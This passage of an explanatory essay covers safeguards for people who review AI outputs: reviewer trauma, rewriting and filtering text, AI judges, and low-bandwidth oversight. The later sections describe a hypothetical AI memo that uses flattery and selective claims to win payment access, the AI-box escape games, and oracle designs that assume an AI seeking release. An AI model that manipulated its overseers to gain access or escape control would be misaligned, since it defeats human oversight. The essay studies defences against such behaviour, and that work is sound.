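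A company therefore can't protect reviewers just by counting their hours, but it would be reckless to conclude that hours don't matter.

### Labelling harmful text for OpenAI

Chatbot reviewers mostly read text, while much of what moderators see is images and video. In the best-known case of people harmed by text, workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of abuse and violence for the outsourcing company Sama to help OpenAI train a filter. *Queering the Audits* (2026) cites Billy Perrigo's 2023 investigation, which reported that such workers earned less than $2 an hour and had inadequate psychological support.

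Sama's staff in Nairobi also moderated Facebook. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one worker there who began seeing his friends' faces in the shadows within weeks of starting. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that thirty former moderators have sued Meta and Sama. The wider dispute was still going on in November 2026, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

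These accounts are good evidence that some workers suffered, but they can't show how many did, or how much of the harm came from the text rather than from low pay and insecure work. Gauthier's findings on stress suggest that these causes would be hard to separate anyway.

### Testers who play the attacker

Red-teamers test an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful outputs. Unlike moderators, they have to elicit the harmful material as well as read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as a cycle. The tester takes on the role of a malicious user, imagines what harm that user might do, gets the system to help, records the result and starts again. Someone checking for racist outputs might spend the day writing as a white supremacist.

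Pendse and colleagues argue that testers face guilt on top of the usual risks because they asked for the harmful text, whereas a moderator can blame whoever posted a video. They describe this as a possible cause of moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that people feel after doing or witnessing something that violates their own morals. Much of their evidence is by analogy. Veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence each had seen. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were milder when she communicated only by text, which is closer to a tester's situation.

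A tester who types a threat into a chatbot has obviously done something very different from killing a person, so the analogy with veterans supports the mechanism better than it supports any estimate of the harm. Some testers have reported nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt in interviews. On the other hand, Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that testers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the work. (They also cite a survey by Spence's team as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators. Spence and DeMarco's own summary of their earlier work gives 34.6%.)

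In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom employers and others often look down on. They took measurements before and after the participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT insult people like themselves. The participants' distress rose sharply, with a d of 1.08 (here, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes). They became more aware of the stigma and thought other people valued their group less, but their self-esteem did not measurably change.

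Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the study had excluded seven applicants with possible trauma symptoms. However, the study had no comparison group with a similarly demanding but harmless task, and participants who found the work frustrating tended to have a larger rise in negative feelings. Nobody later reported lasting distress. The study therefore shows that chatbot text can upset testers quickly, especially when it is about them, but not that it injures them. Professionals who do this work for months might get used to it or get steadily worse.

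### Caps and rotation

The simplest protection is a cap on how much disturbing material each person sees. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on detecting toxic memes, limited its annotators to 50 items a day. Moderators often decide in 10 to 30 seconds, and at that speed 50 items would take less than half an hour. Gauthier's moderators abroad spent three hours a day on distressing content. Both arrangements could count as a cap, but neither team tested whether its limit reduced harm. Gauthier and colleagues list such tests among the research still needed.

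Rotation spreads the same amount of material over more people. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends it for annotators, and the step in Spence and DeMarco's results gives some reason to think it would work. Suppose a company has ten reviewers and enough violent outputs to keep two of them busy full time. If the same two people did this work every day, Spence and DeMarco's figures imply that each would score 4.7 points higher on distress than with rare exposure, a total increase of 9.4 points. If each of the ten reviewers took one day a week instead, the total increase would be only about 2 points.

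But this calculation assumes that exposure caused the differences, and it relies on a very imprecise estimate. The gap between daily and less frequent exposure could be as small as 0.6 points. Weekly exposure would then add about 4.1 points compared with rare exposure, and rotation would raise the total from 9.4 to about 41. A company that tries rotation should measure its effect, particularly since it might also spread false beliefs among more reviewers.

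A filter could send violent or sexual outputs only to reviewers who have agreed to see them. This would at least spare everyone else, such as the person who approves payment memos, who has no need to see such material.

### Breaks and calming images

Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, asked 387 people with moderation experience to judge 200 invented text posts. Everyone had a 30-second break after every 20 posts. One group saw pictures of baby animals during the breaks, another saw beautiful landscapes, and the third saw no pictures.

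Earlier research on the general public suggested that such images reduce stress, but they did little for the moderators. The longer someone had worked in moderation, the worse their experience of the task, and Cook and colleagues think this accumulated strain cancelled out most of the benefit. Savio, Balammal and colleagues describe the result more pessimistically in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), saying that moderators with at least two years' experience reported more stress when researchers introduced the images. These results cast doubt on Pendse and colleagues' suggestion that companies could periodically remind testers of the creative and positive things people make with AI.

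All three groups had breaks, so the experiment can't show whether breaks help. Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, draw on research from other kinds of work, which suggests that people may need 20 minutes or more to recover from emotionally demanding tasks. Short, frequent breaks seem better suited to repetitive screen work. They recommend automatic break reminders based on what a moderator has just seen, because people concentrating on a hard task often don't notice their own state. Moderators would still choose how long the break lasts and what to do during it. This advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it on moderators. Blurring images and muting sound have more direct support.

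### Opting out

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* also recommends letting annotators refuse material. This option is only useful if they know what they are refusing. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study with 15 people who design such tasks, 11 who do them and three from the platforms that connect them, found that each group expected something different from a content warning.

Participants in the Korean study could stop at any time on full pay, and the researchers had warned them in advance. Only one stopped early, although five reacted badly and 14 wanted more time. People absorbed in a task may not want to leave it, and a worker on $2 an hour without that guarantee of pay has a stronger reason to stay. Opt-outs are cheap to offer and fair to reviewers, but someone else still has to watch for signs of distress.

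### Counselling, training and the right to talk

The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's 2025 survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but they were no less distressed in general. The researchers' earlier survey had found no benefit on any measure. These comparisons may understate the benefit of counselling because people who feel worse have more reason to use it. Most moderators in the 2025 survey said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health.

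About three in ten were at least somewhat worried that the service was not confidential, and those people were considerably more distressed. An employer could reasonably fix this first, for instance by using an outside provider that reports nothing about individuals. Some workers have no such service. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based partly on a survey of 160 American data workers, lists the absence of mental health protections among its findings.

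Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at TaskUs whom the company had offered resilience training during paid hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score for secondary trauma was 21.1 in their first three months, 21.5 after about eight months and 21.2 after more than a year. Burnout got slightly worse. The flat trauma score is less encouraging because the study had no group without the training, the company screens applicants for psychological risk, and all six researchers work there.

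Only 131 of the 311 moderators took part in the third survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 had started with an average trauma score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who remained. The difference is small, and some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey. But if the more troubled moderators were leaving, the average could stay flat while individuals got worse.

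Letting moderators talk about their work costs an employer almost nothing. In Gauthier's larger sample, moderators who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms of both PTSD and depression, though the US sample showed no such link. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Spence's team that linked talking to colleagues with lower distress. People who are ill may withdraw from others, so illness could again partly explain these findings.

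Confidentiality agreements make it harder for testers to talk about their work, because a company has good reason to keep newly found weaknesses secret. Pendse and colleagues point out that the agreements may not cover how a tester felt. A company could make this explicit in the contract and set aside time for testers to talk after a session. Theatre companies do something similar with actors who play violent or traumatised characters, to help them separate themselves from the role.

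### The effect on verdicts

The teams led by Gauthier, Spence and Savio measured symptoms but not the accuracy of decisions, so their studies don't show whether injured reviewers judge less well, though it seems obvious that they would. A third of Spence and DeMarco's moderators thought the wellbeing service made them more productive, which is an opinion about output rather than accuracy. Mihalache and Szostak argue from theories of mental fatigue that accuracy depends on recovery. Pendse and colleagues suggest that stress makes testers less inventive, so they find fewer weaknesses, but leave this for others to test.

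The closest thing to direct evidence that injury affects reviewers' judgment is one participant in the Korean study, who passively accepted the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of contesting them. If this were common, injury would raise the false approval rate. But injury could also leave reviewers constantly on guard, in which case they may reject harmless outputs, or make them want to avoid the material, in which case they may skim it and both approve harmful outputs and reject harmless ones. An employer can't correct for these errors without knowing which of these effects is occurring.

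A company could test whether reviewers wrongly approve more outputs after a stretch of disturbing work by planting outputs with known faults and comparing the false approval rate before and after. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, it would need about 680 planted outputs in each period. One reviewer could hardly judge that many, but a team of 20 could judge 34 each. This would reveal a change in the team's average without identifying which reviewers had changed.

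Using health questionnaires to decide whose verdicts to trust would be a mistake, because reviewers who could lose work by admitting to symptoms will hide them. Gauthier and colleagues propose asking moderators to rate their distress during a shift and showing each person's results only to that person. The company can use planted outputs to test reviewers' verdicts directly, and leave the health records with the clinicians. Most planted outputs can be dull, because a reviewer who has started to skim will miss a wrong figure as readily as a threat. Only disturbing ones, however, would show that a reviewer had become numb to disturbing material.

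## Rewriting text before a person reads it

Besides limiting exposure and offering counselling, a company can alter disturbing or persuasive output before the reviewer sees it, by hiding, softening or summarising parts of it. Researchers first tried this with images. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an image a moderator needs to see to judge it correctly.

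### Blurred images

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried greyscale and blurred images with moderators working in Google's live review queues. Greyscale improved the moderators' mood without stopping them from catching the most violent material, but blurring irritated them.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested how blurring images affected crowd workers, who each sorted nine images into categories such as nudity, gore and safe content. A medium blur that they couldn't remove cut accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one cut it by 27. Other workers could clear a strong blur with a slider, or by clicking on or hovering over small regions. Their accuracy was close to that of people who saw the images unblurred.

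Hovering to reveal blurred images seemed the least tiring. In that group, 18% thought such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images and 51% of those who clicked to reveal blurred ones. None of these controls reduced negative mood, and viewing nine images is a poor test of how a full-time job would affect reviewers.

To protect a person who reviews text, a company has to change the words. Blurring can work on an image because people recognise a wound from its outline without seeing the detail. But the harm in a sentence lies in its meaning, so a reader who understands it well enough to judge it has already taken in most of what is harmful, and nobody can judge a sentence that is too blurred to read.

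### Softened insults

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that alters hate speech before a moderator reads it. The program covers the name of the targeted group in grey and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. In one comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", it hides the word "women" and changes "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". A moderator can click on either change to see the original.

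Park and colleagues asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. Participants chose whether to delete each comment and rated how hateful it was from 1 to 5. Their average age was 24, and only 11 had moderated an online community. Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different version of the comments.

| What the group saw | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Severity rating | Minutes taken |
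|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.79 | 62% | 3.94 | 18.1 |
| Hidden targets | 0.75 | 54% | 3.56 | 18.1 |
| Reworded insults | 0.80 | 67% | 3.66 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on a click | 0.79 | 71% | 3.58 | 25.2 |

(The severity ratings are for the hateful comments only.)

The false approval rate was therefore 38% for people who read the originals, 46% with hidden targets and 29% with the full program. These differences and those in accuracy could be due to chance. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

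The gain from the full program also looks less impressive because people using it seem to have deleted more harmless comments. Half of all the comments were harmless, so the averages imply that people wrongly deleted about 13% of these with the full program, compared with about 4% when they read the originals. Softened text may simply have made participants more inclined to delete. One said she often imagined the worst possible original and deleted the comment on that basis.

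The program did not measurably protect mood. On a scale from −24 to 24, where higher scores mean better mood, the average fell from 12.0 to 2.0 among people who read the originals and from 10.4 to −0.3 among those with the full program. Participants also became more tired, and the groups' final scores for mood and tiredness did not differ reliably. Even so, 75% of the people who read reworded insults thought the rewording had protected their wellbeing.

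Park and colleagues suggest that the softer wording did help, but that participants lost the benefit by spending over 40% longer on the comments and trying to guess the original words. The results for the group with hidden targets fit this explanation. That group took no longer than the control group and had the smallest changes in mood and fatigue, though these too may be due to chance. The session was also short, so it would not have shown a benefit that builds up over weeks of work.

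The clearest effect was on severity ratings, which were significantly lower in all three groups that read altered comments. The altered comments are easier on reviewers, but the ratings then understate how hateful the original comments were. This may do little harm when reviewers can only keep or delete a comment. If the rating decides how long to suspend someone or whether to report a threat, reviewers will be too lenient. Adding a fixed correction to every rating would not solve this, because rewording softens some comments more than others.

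Hiding the name of the targeted group also hid some of the evidence, because in several comments the name was itself a slur. In interviews, participants who could not see the original words said they now wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Participants who could click on the covers to see the original words could catch these slurs. About half of the interviewees with this option used it often, but one man used it only twice in the session because he found it less stressful not to look.

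Some participants thought the changes had also kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions. One person who read the originals began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong, which resembles what happened to the Facebook moderators in Phoenix. But Park and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so the only evidence for this benefit is participants' impressions.

A company would probably get worse results than these, because the study relied on manual work that nobody could do for thousands of outputs a day. GPT-4o wrote ten reworded versions of each comment, and the researchers picked the best three by hand. People had also marked the insults and targets in advance.

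### The payment memo, reworded

The harm in an insult is often concentrated in a few words that a program can find and replace. Persuasion is more spread out. Suppose the AI system that wants access to the payment system includes this passage in its memo:

> Thank you for the care you take with these reviews. You know this business better than anyone, so you will see why this can't wait. Last year 90 payments went out late because I had to ask for approval, and small suppliers suffered for it. Three similar companies have given their systems full access without any problems. In my tests, which covered only small invoices, full access looked likely to halve late payments. Please don't make these families wait another month.

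A rewriting layer might turn it into this:

> The system requests full access to payments. Last year 90 payments went out late because it had to ask for approval. Three similar companies have given their systems full access without problems. Full access would halve late payments.

The rewrite removes the thanks, flattery, urgency and appeal to guilt, but keeps all the main claims. Removing those cues is useful, but in the persuasion experiments they were a poor predictor of how far people changed their minds, while the number of factual claims was a good one.

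Suppose the accounts show 60 late payments, of which only 15 were waiting for approval. The memo is then wrong about both the number and the cause, and full access could cut late payments by a quarter at most. Rewriting has not corrected these errors, and it may have made the claims more credible because they now read like a neutral summary by the company. The memo could also have left out relevant evidence, such as a fourth company that gave its system full access and lost money to fraud, and rewording it would not reveal the omission.

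The rewritten version loses the word "likely" and the warning that the tests covered only small invoices. It also hides the flattery, which was a good reason to distrust the rest of the memo. A rewriting layer should therefore note what it removed, such as "one compliment and two appeals to urgency", so that the reviewer knows about the attempted manipulation without reading it.

Sheer quantity is the other problem. A 600-word memo might make 40 claims, and a layer that changes only the tone will pass on all 40. A summary would be shorter, but then the summarising model decides which claims the reviewer sees. If its instruction is to keep the most important points, it may well keep the most persuasive ones. It would be safer to keep the claims that bear on the company's own list of checks, and to have someone look them up before the reviewer reads anything:

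| Claim | What the check found |
|---|---|
| 90 payments were late last year | The accounts show 60 |
| They were late because the system had to ask for approval | True of 15 |
| Three similar companies have given full access without problems | No names supplied, so nobody could check |
| Full access would halve late payments | Tested on small invoices only; at most a quarter were waiting for approval |

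This table protects the reviewer better than the reworded passage does, but only because a person or program has done the checking. It still doesn't mention the fourth company, which somebody can find only by asking a question not raised in the memo.

### What rewriting loses

The best measurements of what gets lost in rewriting come from research on confidential information. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested how well language models can remove secrets from a text while leaving the rest. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 student essays, company emails and government emails, and wrote 187 confidentiality policies to determine which of those facts were sensitive.

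Each model then tried to make a text comply with a policy. It could mask words, which means deleting them, or rewrite the text once or several times. Another model checked which facts a reader could still infer. A perfect result would be 100% in both columns:

| Model and method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% |
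| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The last row has the highest removal rate in Jeon and colleagues' main comparison. Suppose that 10 of the payment memo's 40 claims are ones the reviewer should not see and the other 30 are useful. At these rates, two rewrites by GPT-5-mini would leave about 2 of the unwanted claims and only 11 of the useful ones. Masking by GPT-5 would leave about 6 unwanted claims and 24 useful ones.

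It is also hard to notice what a fluent rewrite has lost. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the texts once, it kept 55% of the facts that were not sensitive, compared with 82% when it masked the texts instead. Yet a model that scored overall similarity to the original rated the rewritten texts slightly higher (80 against 78), and also rated them more readable. Masking leaves gaps that a reviewer can see and ask about, so a company should probably accept the clumsier text.

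Rewriting can also add claims that the original did not make. Jeon and colleagues checked 4,460 statements in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 and found that the originals did not support 3.36% of them. Some of these may be harmless, such as a false name in place of a real one. But at that rate, a rewritten memo with 30 claims would contain about one that the system never made. The reviewer might approve the request because of that claim, or blame the system for a mistake introduced by the rewriting.

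Removing secrets from a text is only loosely comparable to removing persuasion. Secrets are hard to remove because readers can work them out from scattered hints, whereas a compliment is easy to find and delete. Selective evidence is probably harder to fix than a secret, because correcting it requires information that the writer left out. Newer models may also do better than those in the table. Jeon and colleagues advise against fully automatic redaction in high-stakes settings without rigorous human oversight, so somebody would still have to read the originals.

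The lost caveat about small invoices in the payment memo is an invented example, but rewriting has caused similar losses in practice. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) built a collection of harmful AI answers for testing filters. They had one model write the answers and another paraphrase them sentence by sentence, with instructions to preserve the intent. They noticed that the paraphrasing sometimes changed the exact meaning and removed hedges the first model had included.

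Losing the hedges suited Waibl and colleagues' purpose, because an answer without them is more plainly harmful. For a reviewer it is a serious loss, since hedges show how much confidence the system expressed in a claim. Waibl and colleagues did not count how often hedges were lost, and their paraphrasing model dates from 2023. A newer model told to keep every qualification would probably do better. A simpler precaution is to let the rewriting layer delete whole sentences but not reword the ones it keeps. This would prevent it from changing "might" to "will", though it could still delete a caveat in its own sentence.

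### Filters and AI judges

Rewriting loses information, so a company should not rewrite every output. It can use a filter to sort them. The filter might pass an ordinary output to the reviewer unchanged, send one with many factual claims to someone who can check them, and hold back one that flatters or threatens the reader. The filter may be a small program trained for the purpose or an AI judge, a general language model instructed to assess the text.

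A filter or judge can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Waibl and colleagues measured both errors by giving 23 filters and judges 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones, each with the request that had prompted it. The five best at detection caught 94 to 96% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 0 to 6.9% of the harmless ones.

Manipulation was one of the harder categories to detect. Its average detection rate was 77.9%, with individual systems ranging from 4% to 95%, compared with an average of 93.4% for answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The category covers scams, phishing, misinformation and psychological manipulation, so many of the answers help a user manipulate someone else. A memo that manipulates its own reader could be harder to spot because it need not mention a harmful purpose. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline requests, which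 are the most likely to confuse a filter.

Even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are manipulative. Ministral 3B, a small general model, had the highest detection rate, at 95%, and a false alarm rate of 6.9%. It would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 683 others, so only about one in eight flagged outputs would be manipulative. GPT-5.2 would catch 89. It raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless answers in the test, but with so small a sample, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.3%, which would mean about 130 false alarms.

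Which of these is better depends on what happens to a flagged output. If the filter sends it to a claim checker, 683 false alarms take some working time, and catching six more manipulative outputs may justify that time. If the filter blocks what it flags, the company loses hundreds of sound outputs. Reviewers who see many false alarms may also start to ignore the alarms, and a reviewer may relax when the filter raises no alarm, which is automation bias again. Hiding the filter's score from the reviewer would reduce both risks.

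A filter may perform worse on a company's own outputs than it did in a published test. The wording of a judge's instructions alone can substantially change its accuracy. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a short instruction with a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at classifying requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%.

Test examples can mislead too. In the researchers' first run, a Mistral model acting as judge scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. This made them suspicious, because another Mistral model had written some of the examples. After they paraphrased those examples, the judge's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the judge had been picking up traces of the other Mistral model's style. A company that tests a filter should therefore use examples from several sources, including the system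 under review.

The main objection to AI judges is that the text may mislead them too. A judge can accept a false claim or a slanted argument for the same reasons a person would, and a judge that resembles the system under review may also share its blind spots. The same objection applies to a model that rewrites the text. If a slanted memo misleads that model, the rewrite may keep the slant in neutral wording.

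An AI judge can also be misled, which is a strong reason not to let one approve anything alone, but a weaker reason not to use one. A judge is useful if it catches some of the outputs that would have misled the reviewer, and it will catch more if its knowledge and task differ from the reviewer's. A judge asked whether a memo is trustworthy may weigh the memo's arguments. Those arguments have less influence if the judge is asked to list every sentence that addresses the reader, or every number without a source. A model from another developer may also have different blind spots, though this is worth testing, since many models learn from similar data.

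Checking a random sample of the outputs that the filter passed will reveal little about what it missed. In the example with Ministral 3B, the more than 9,000 outputs that the filter passed included 5 manipulative ones. A person who read 200 of these outputs at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the 5. Planting manipulative outputs and counting how many get through is far more efficient, though it can only test for kinds of manipulation that somebody has thought of.

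### Who may see the original

Some reviewers have to see the original because the company will use its exact words. If an AI system drafts an email to customers, a reviewer who approves a softened paraphrase hasn't approved the email that will be sent. With the payment memo, the company will act on the request but won't reuse the wording, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the reviewer reads the original.

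Hate speech falls somewhere in between. Park and colleagues argue that a decision about a softened comment can reasonably apply to the original, because the rewording changes only the style and not the content. The hidden slurs are a counterexample, because their style was what made them offensive. Park and colleagues also point out that a user who appeals against a deletion will defend words the moderator may never have seen. Whoever hears the appeal should therefore read the original.

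A company should keep every original unaltered, whoever is allowed to open it. Someone also has to compare a sample of originals with their rewritten versions, looking for missing caveats, lost facts and invented claims. This person is the most exposed to manipulation, so they should not have the authority to approve requests. If an original persuades them, they then can't grant the request in it. They could still accept bad rewrites, so a colleague should recheck part of the sample.

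The reviewer who decides on the payment request could begin with the rewritten version and the results of the checks. If the exact wording of a claim matters, they could ask for that sentence alone. They should be able to open the full original memo only after recording a verdict and their reasons. If they then want to change a refusal to an approval, the case should go to a colleague who has read only the checked version. This adds some delay, but it prevents the memo's wording alone from getting a request approved.

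These rules will fail if opening an original is too easy or too hard. The man who looked only twice in the hate speech experiment was understandably protecting himself, but he was also judging comments he had not fully seen. The tiring click-to-reveal design in Das and colleagues' experiment suggests that making people uncover a text piece by piece could encourage them to do the same. A company could record how often each reviewer opens originals, because a reviewer who never opens them may be approving whatever the rewriting layer produces, while the layer does not protect one who always does.

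## Showing the overseer only small pieces

Rewording a memo still lets most of its claims through. A more drastic safeguard is to let the system send each reviewer so little that it cannot manipulate them. AI researchers took up this idea because they feared systems much more persuasive than today's. A series of role-playing games was an early source of that fear.

### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought such an AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers. He offered to play the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him in a private chat for at least two hours, and could keep him confined by refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky promised $10 to the first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, and $20 to the second, David McFadzean, if they kept him confined, but both let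 him out. He announced both games that July in a mailing-list post, *AI-Box Experiments*.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three later games played for thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The players agreed to reveal nothing except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a transcript would insist that they would have resisted. He may be right, but the secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the gatekeepers were persuaded by a good argument, got tired, or gave in to something that would have worked on nobody else. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and some have written about it, including a winner in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and a loser in *I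 played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Players with a surprising result are probably more likely to write about it, so these accounts can't give a success rate.

The rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also leave out most of what protects a real reviewer. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or end the conversation early, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. The games are reasonable evidence that some people who feel certain they could refuse a request are wrong. A company can learn little from them about how often a reviewer who can check the accounts would give in.

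### Counting bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so n bits can distinguish 2^n messages. A choice among four options carries 2 bits. Ten such choices carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish 1,048,576 sets of answers.

The 600-word payment memo has about 3,600 characters, counting spaces. Most are easy to guess from the preceding text (after "paymen", the next letter is almost certainly "t"), so they carry far less information than randomly chosen letters would. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit per character, so the memo contains roughly 3,600 bits.

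Newer estimates are close to this. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses language models to estimate 3.7 bits per token of three or four characters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for GPT-5's, with punctuation and digits removed. Depending on the estimate, the memo carries between 2,700 and 4,400 bits, at least 130 times as many as the ten choices.

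Bits measure how many different messages the system could have sent, and so how finely it could tailor one to its reader, but not how much a message affects someone. For example, the threat "Approve this or I will leak your emails" takes only about 40 bits. Ten multiple-choice answers are safer partly because they are short, but also because the company writes the options and would not include a threat.

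### The payment request as a form

In low-bandwidth oversight, each person sees only small, restricted pieces of information. Three AI researchers, Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and William Saunders, discussed the idea at length online. A company could apply a simple version of it to the payment request:

1. Before any request arrives, the company writes ten questions with four possible answers each. It also decides what conditions a request must meet.
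2. The system picks one answer to each question and can't add any text.
3. A program sends each answer to a different employee, along with the records needed to check it. Nobody sees the other nine answers.
4. Each employee reports what the records show.
5. The program compares the ten reports with the company's conditions, and approves the request only if it meets all of them.

Four of the ten results might look like this:

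| Question | System's answer | Employee's report |
|---|---|---|
| How many payments were late last year? | 70 to 99 | 60 |
| What share of them were waiting for approval? | More than three quarters | A quarter |
| How large are the payments it needs to make? | Any size | None of the 15 delayed payments was over £5,000 |
| On which invoices has it tested full access? | Small ones only | Small ones only |

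If one condition is that most late payments were waiting for approval, the program refuses the request. No employee has read that small suppliers are suffering or that they know the business better than anyone. The company can also read all 40 possible answers in advance and reword any that might sway the recipient. It could never do this with every possible memo.

### Security amplification

Christiano explains the theory behind this in *Universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Security amplification means combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of its members. Adding people is not enough, because an argument that convinces one careful reviewer would probably convince ten similar ones.

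His argument has four steps:

1. Among all the attacks that would work on one person, find the simplest, and call its complexity k.
2. Suppose the group can split every question into pieces simpler than k.
3. No piece can then be an attack, so every member keeps cooperating.
4. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than k. A group made up of such groups should be harder still to attack.

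To measure a question's complexity, Christiano imagines someone picking questions at random without any bad intentions. If a question Q would come up with probability μ(Q), its complexity is −log μ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a question with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

On this measure, a piece is simpler than the question it came from if it could also have come from many other questions. "How many payments were late last year?" might come up in dozens of financial reviews. "Will the baker on Mill Street go bankrupt if he waits another month for his money?" could hardly come from anything but this memo, so splitting it off achieves nothing. Christiano calculates that if every question has 16 pieces, each piece has to lose about 5 bits of information about the whole. He is sure that his definition is not the right one and expects somebody to find a better one.

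Christiano also guesses how simple a piece needs to be. He would feel fairly safe if there were 10^8 possible questions a person could receive, and fairly unsafe if there were 10^30. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. At one bit per character, that is a phrase of four or five words and a sentence of about 17 words. He chose the lower figure because people could test it. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and he suspects that with a little selection they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

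The ten-question form carries 20 bits, so even someone who read all of it would be under his lower limit. The memo is 36 times his upper limit. No persuasion experiment has come close to this range. The slowed-down AI that tied with coached debaters, for example, used about 2,000 bits per conversation. The limits therefore rest on one researcher's intuition, though a company could test short messages on its own staff.

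Christiano was mainly thinking about how to train AI, and most of the "people" in his scheme would be copies of a model that imitates a careful person. Unlike a human employee, each copy could start with no memory of earlier work. The full scheme also lets members pass text along without reading it. For instance, one member might decide that the answer depends on whether claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2, without reading the claims, and leave that to others. Christiano later wrote that this procedure can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

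### Short lists and unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two designs for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would eventually get it released.

The first design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to choose from a list that people have already judged safe, but its answers can still be useful. Armstrong gives an example in *Contest*, in which he offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. A funder has a million research projects to choose from. The oracle names one, the funder supports it along with another picked at random, and the oracle earns its reward if its choice has done better after a year. Naming one project in a million takes 20 bits, the same as the payment form, and the funder never reads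 an argument from the oracle.

The second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length but earns a reward only when nobody reads them. A company could use it to forecast late payments:

1. The system predicts how many payments will be late next quarter.
2. A random draw hides the prediction from everyone, perhaps one time in 20.
3. If the prediction is hidden, a program waits until the quarter ends and rewards the system according to how close it was.
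4. If it isn't hidden, the finance manager reads it, and the system gets no reward whatever happens.

Manipulating the finance manager through a prediction would therefore not increase the system's reward. If the reward is −(F − o)², where F is the true number and o is the prediction, the system does best by predicting the average value it expects F to have when nobody reads the prediction.

A forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it can be wrong once somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies, in a simulation where publishing a forecast changed the result. A company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The experiment illustrates this side effect, but the network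 was too simple to test whether the design prevents manipulation.

The bigger limitation is that the company has to be able to measure the outcome. To ask what would happen if the system had full access, the company would have to grant that access whenever the draw hid the answer, which is the risk the review exists to control. It could instead ask about a trial with a low payment limit.

The design also assumes that the system optimizes only for its reward on the current question. Nobody can guarantee this for a language model, but developers could apply the principle in training by rewarding a model for being right rather than for winning approval, as Wen's team did with some of its models.

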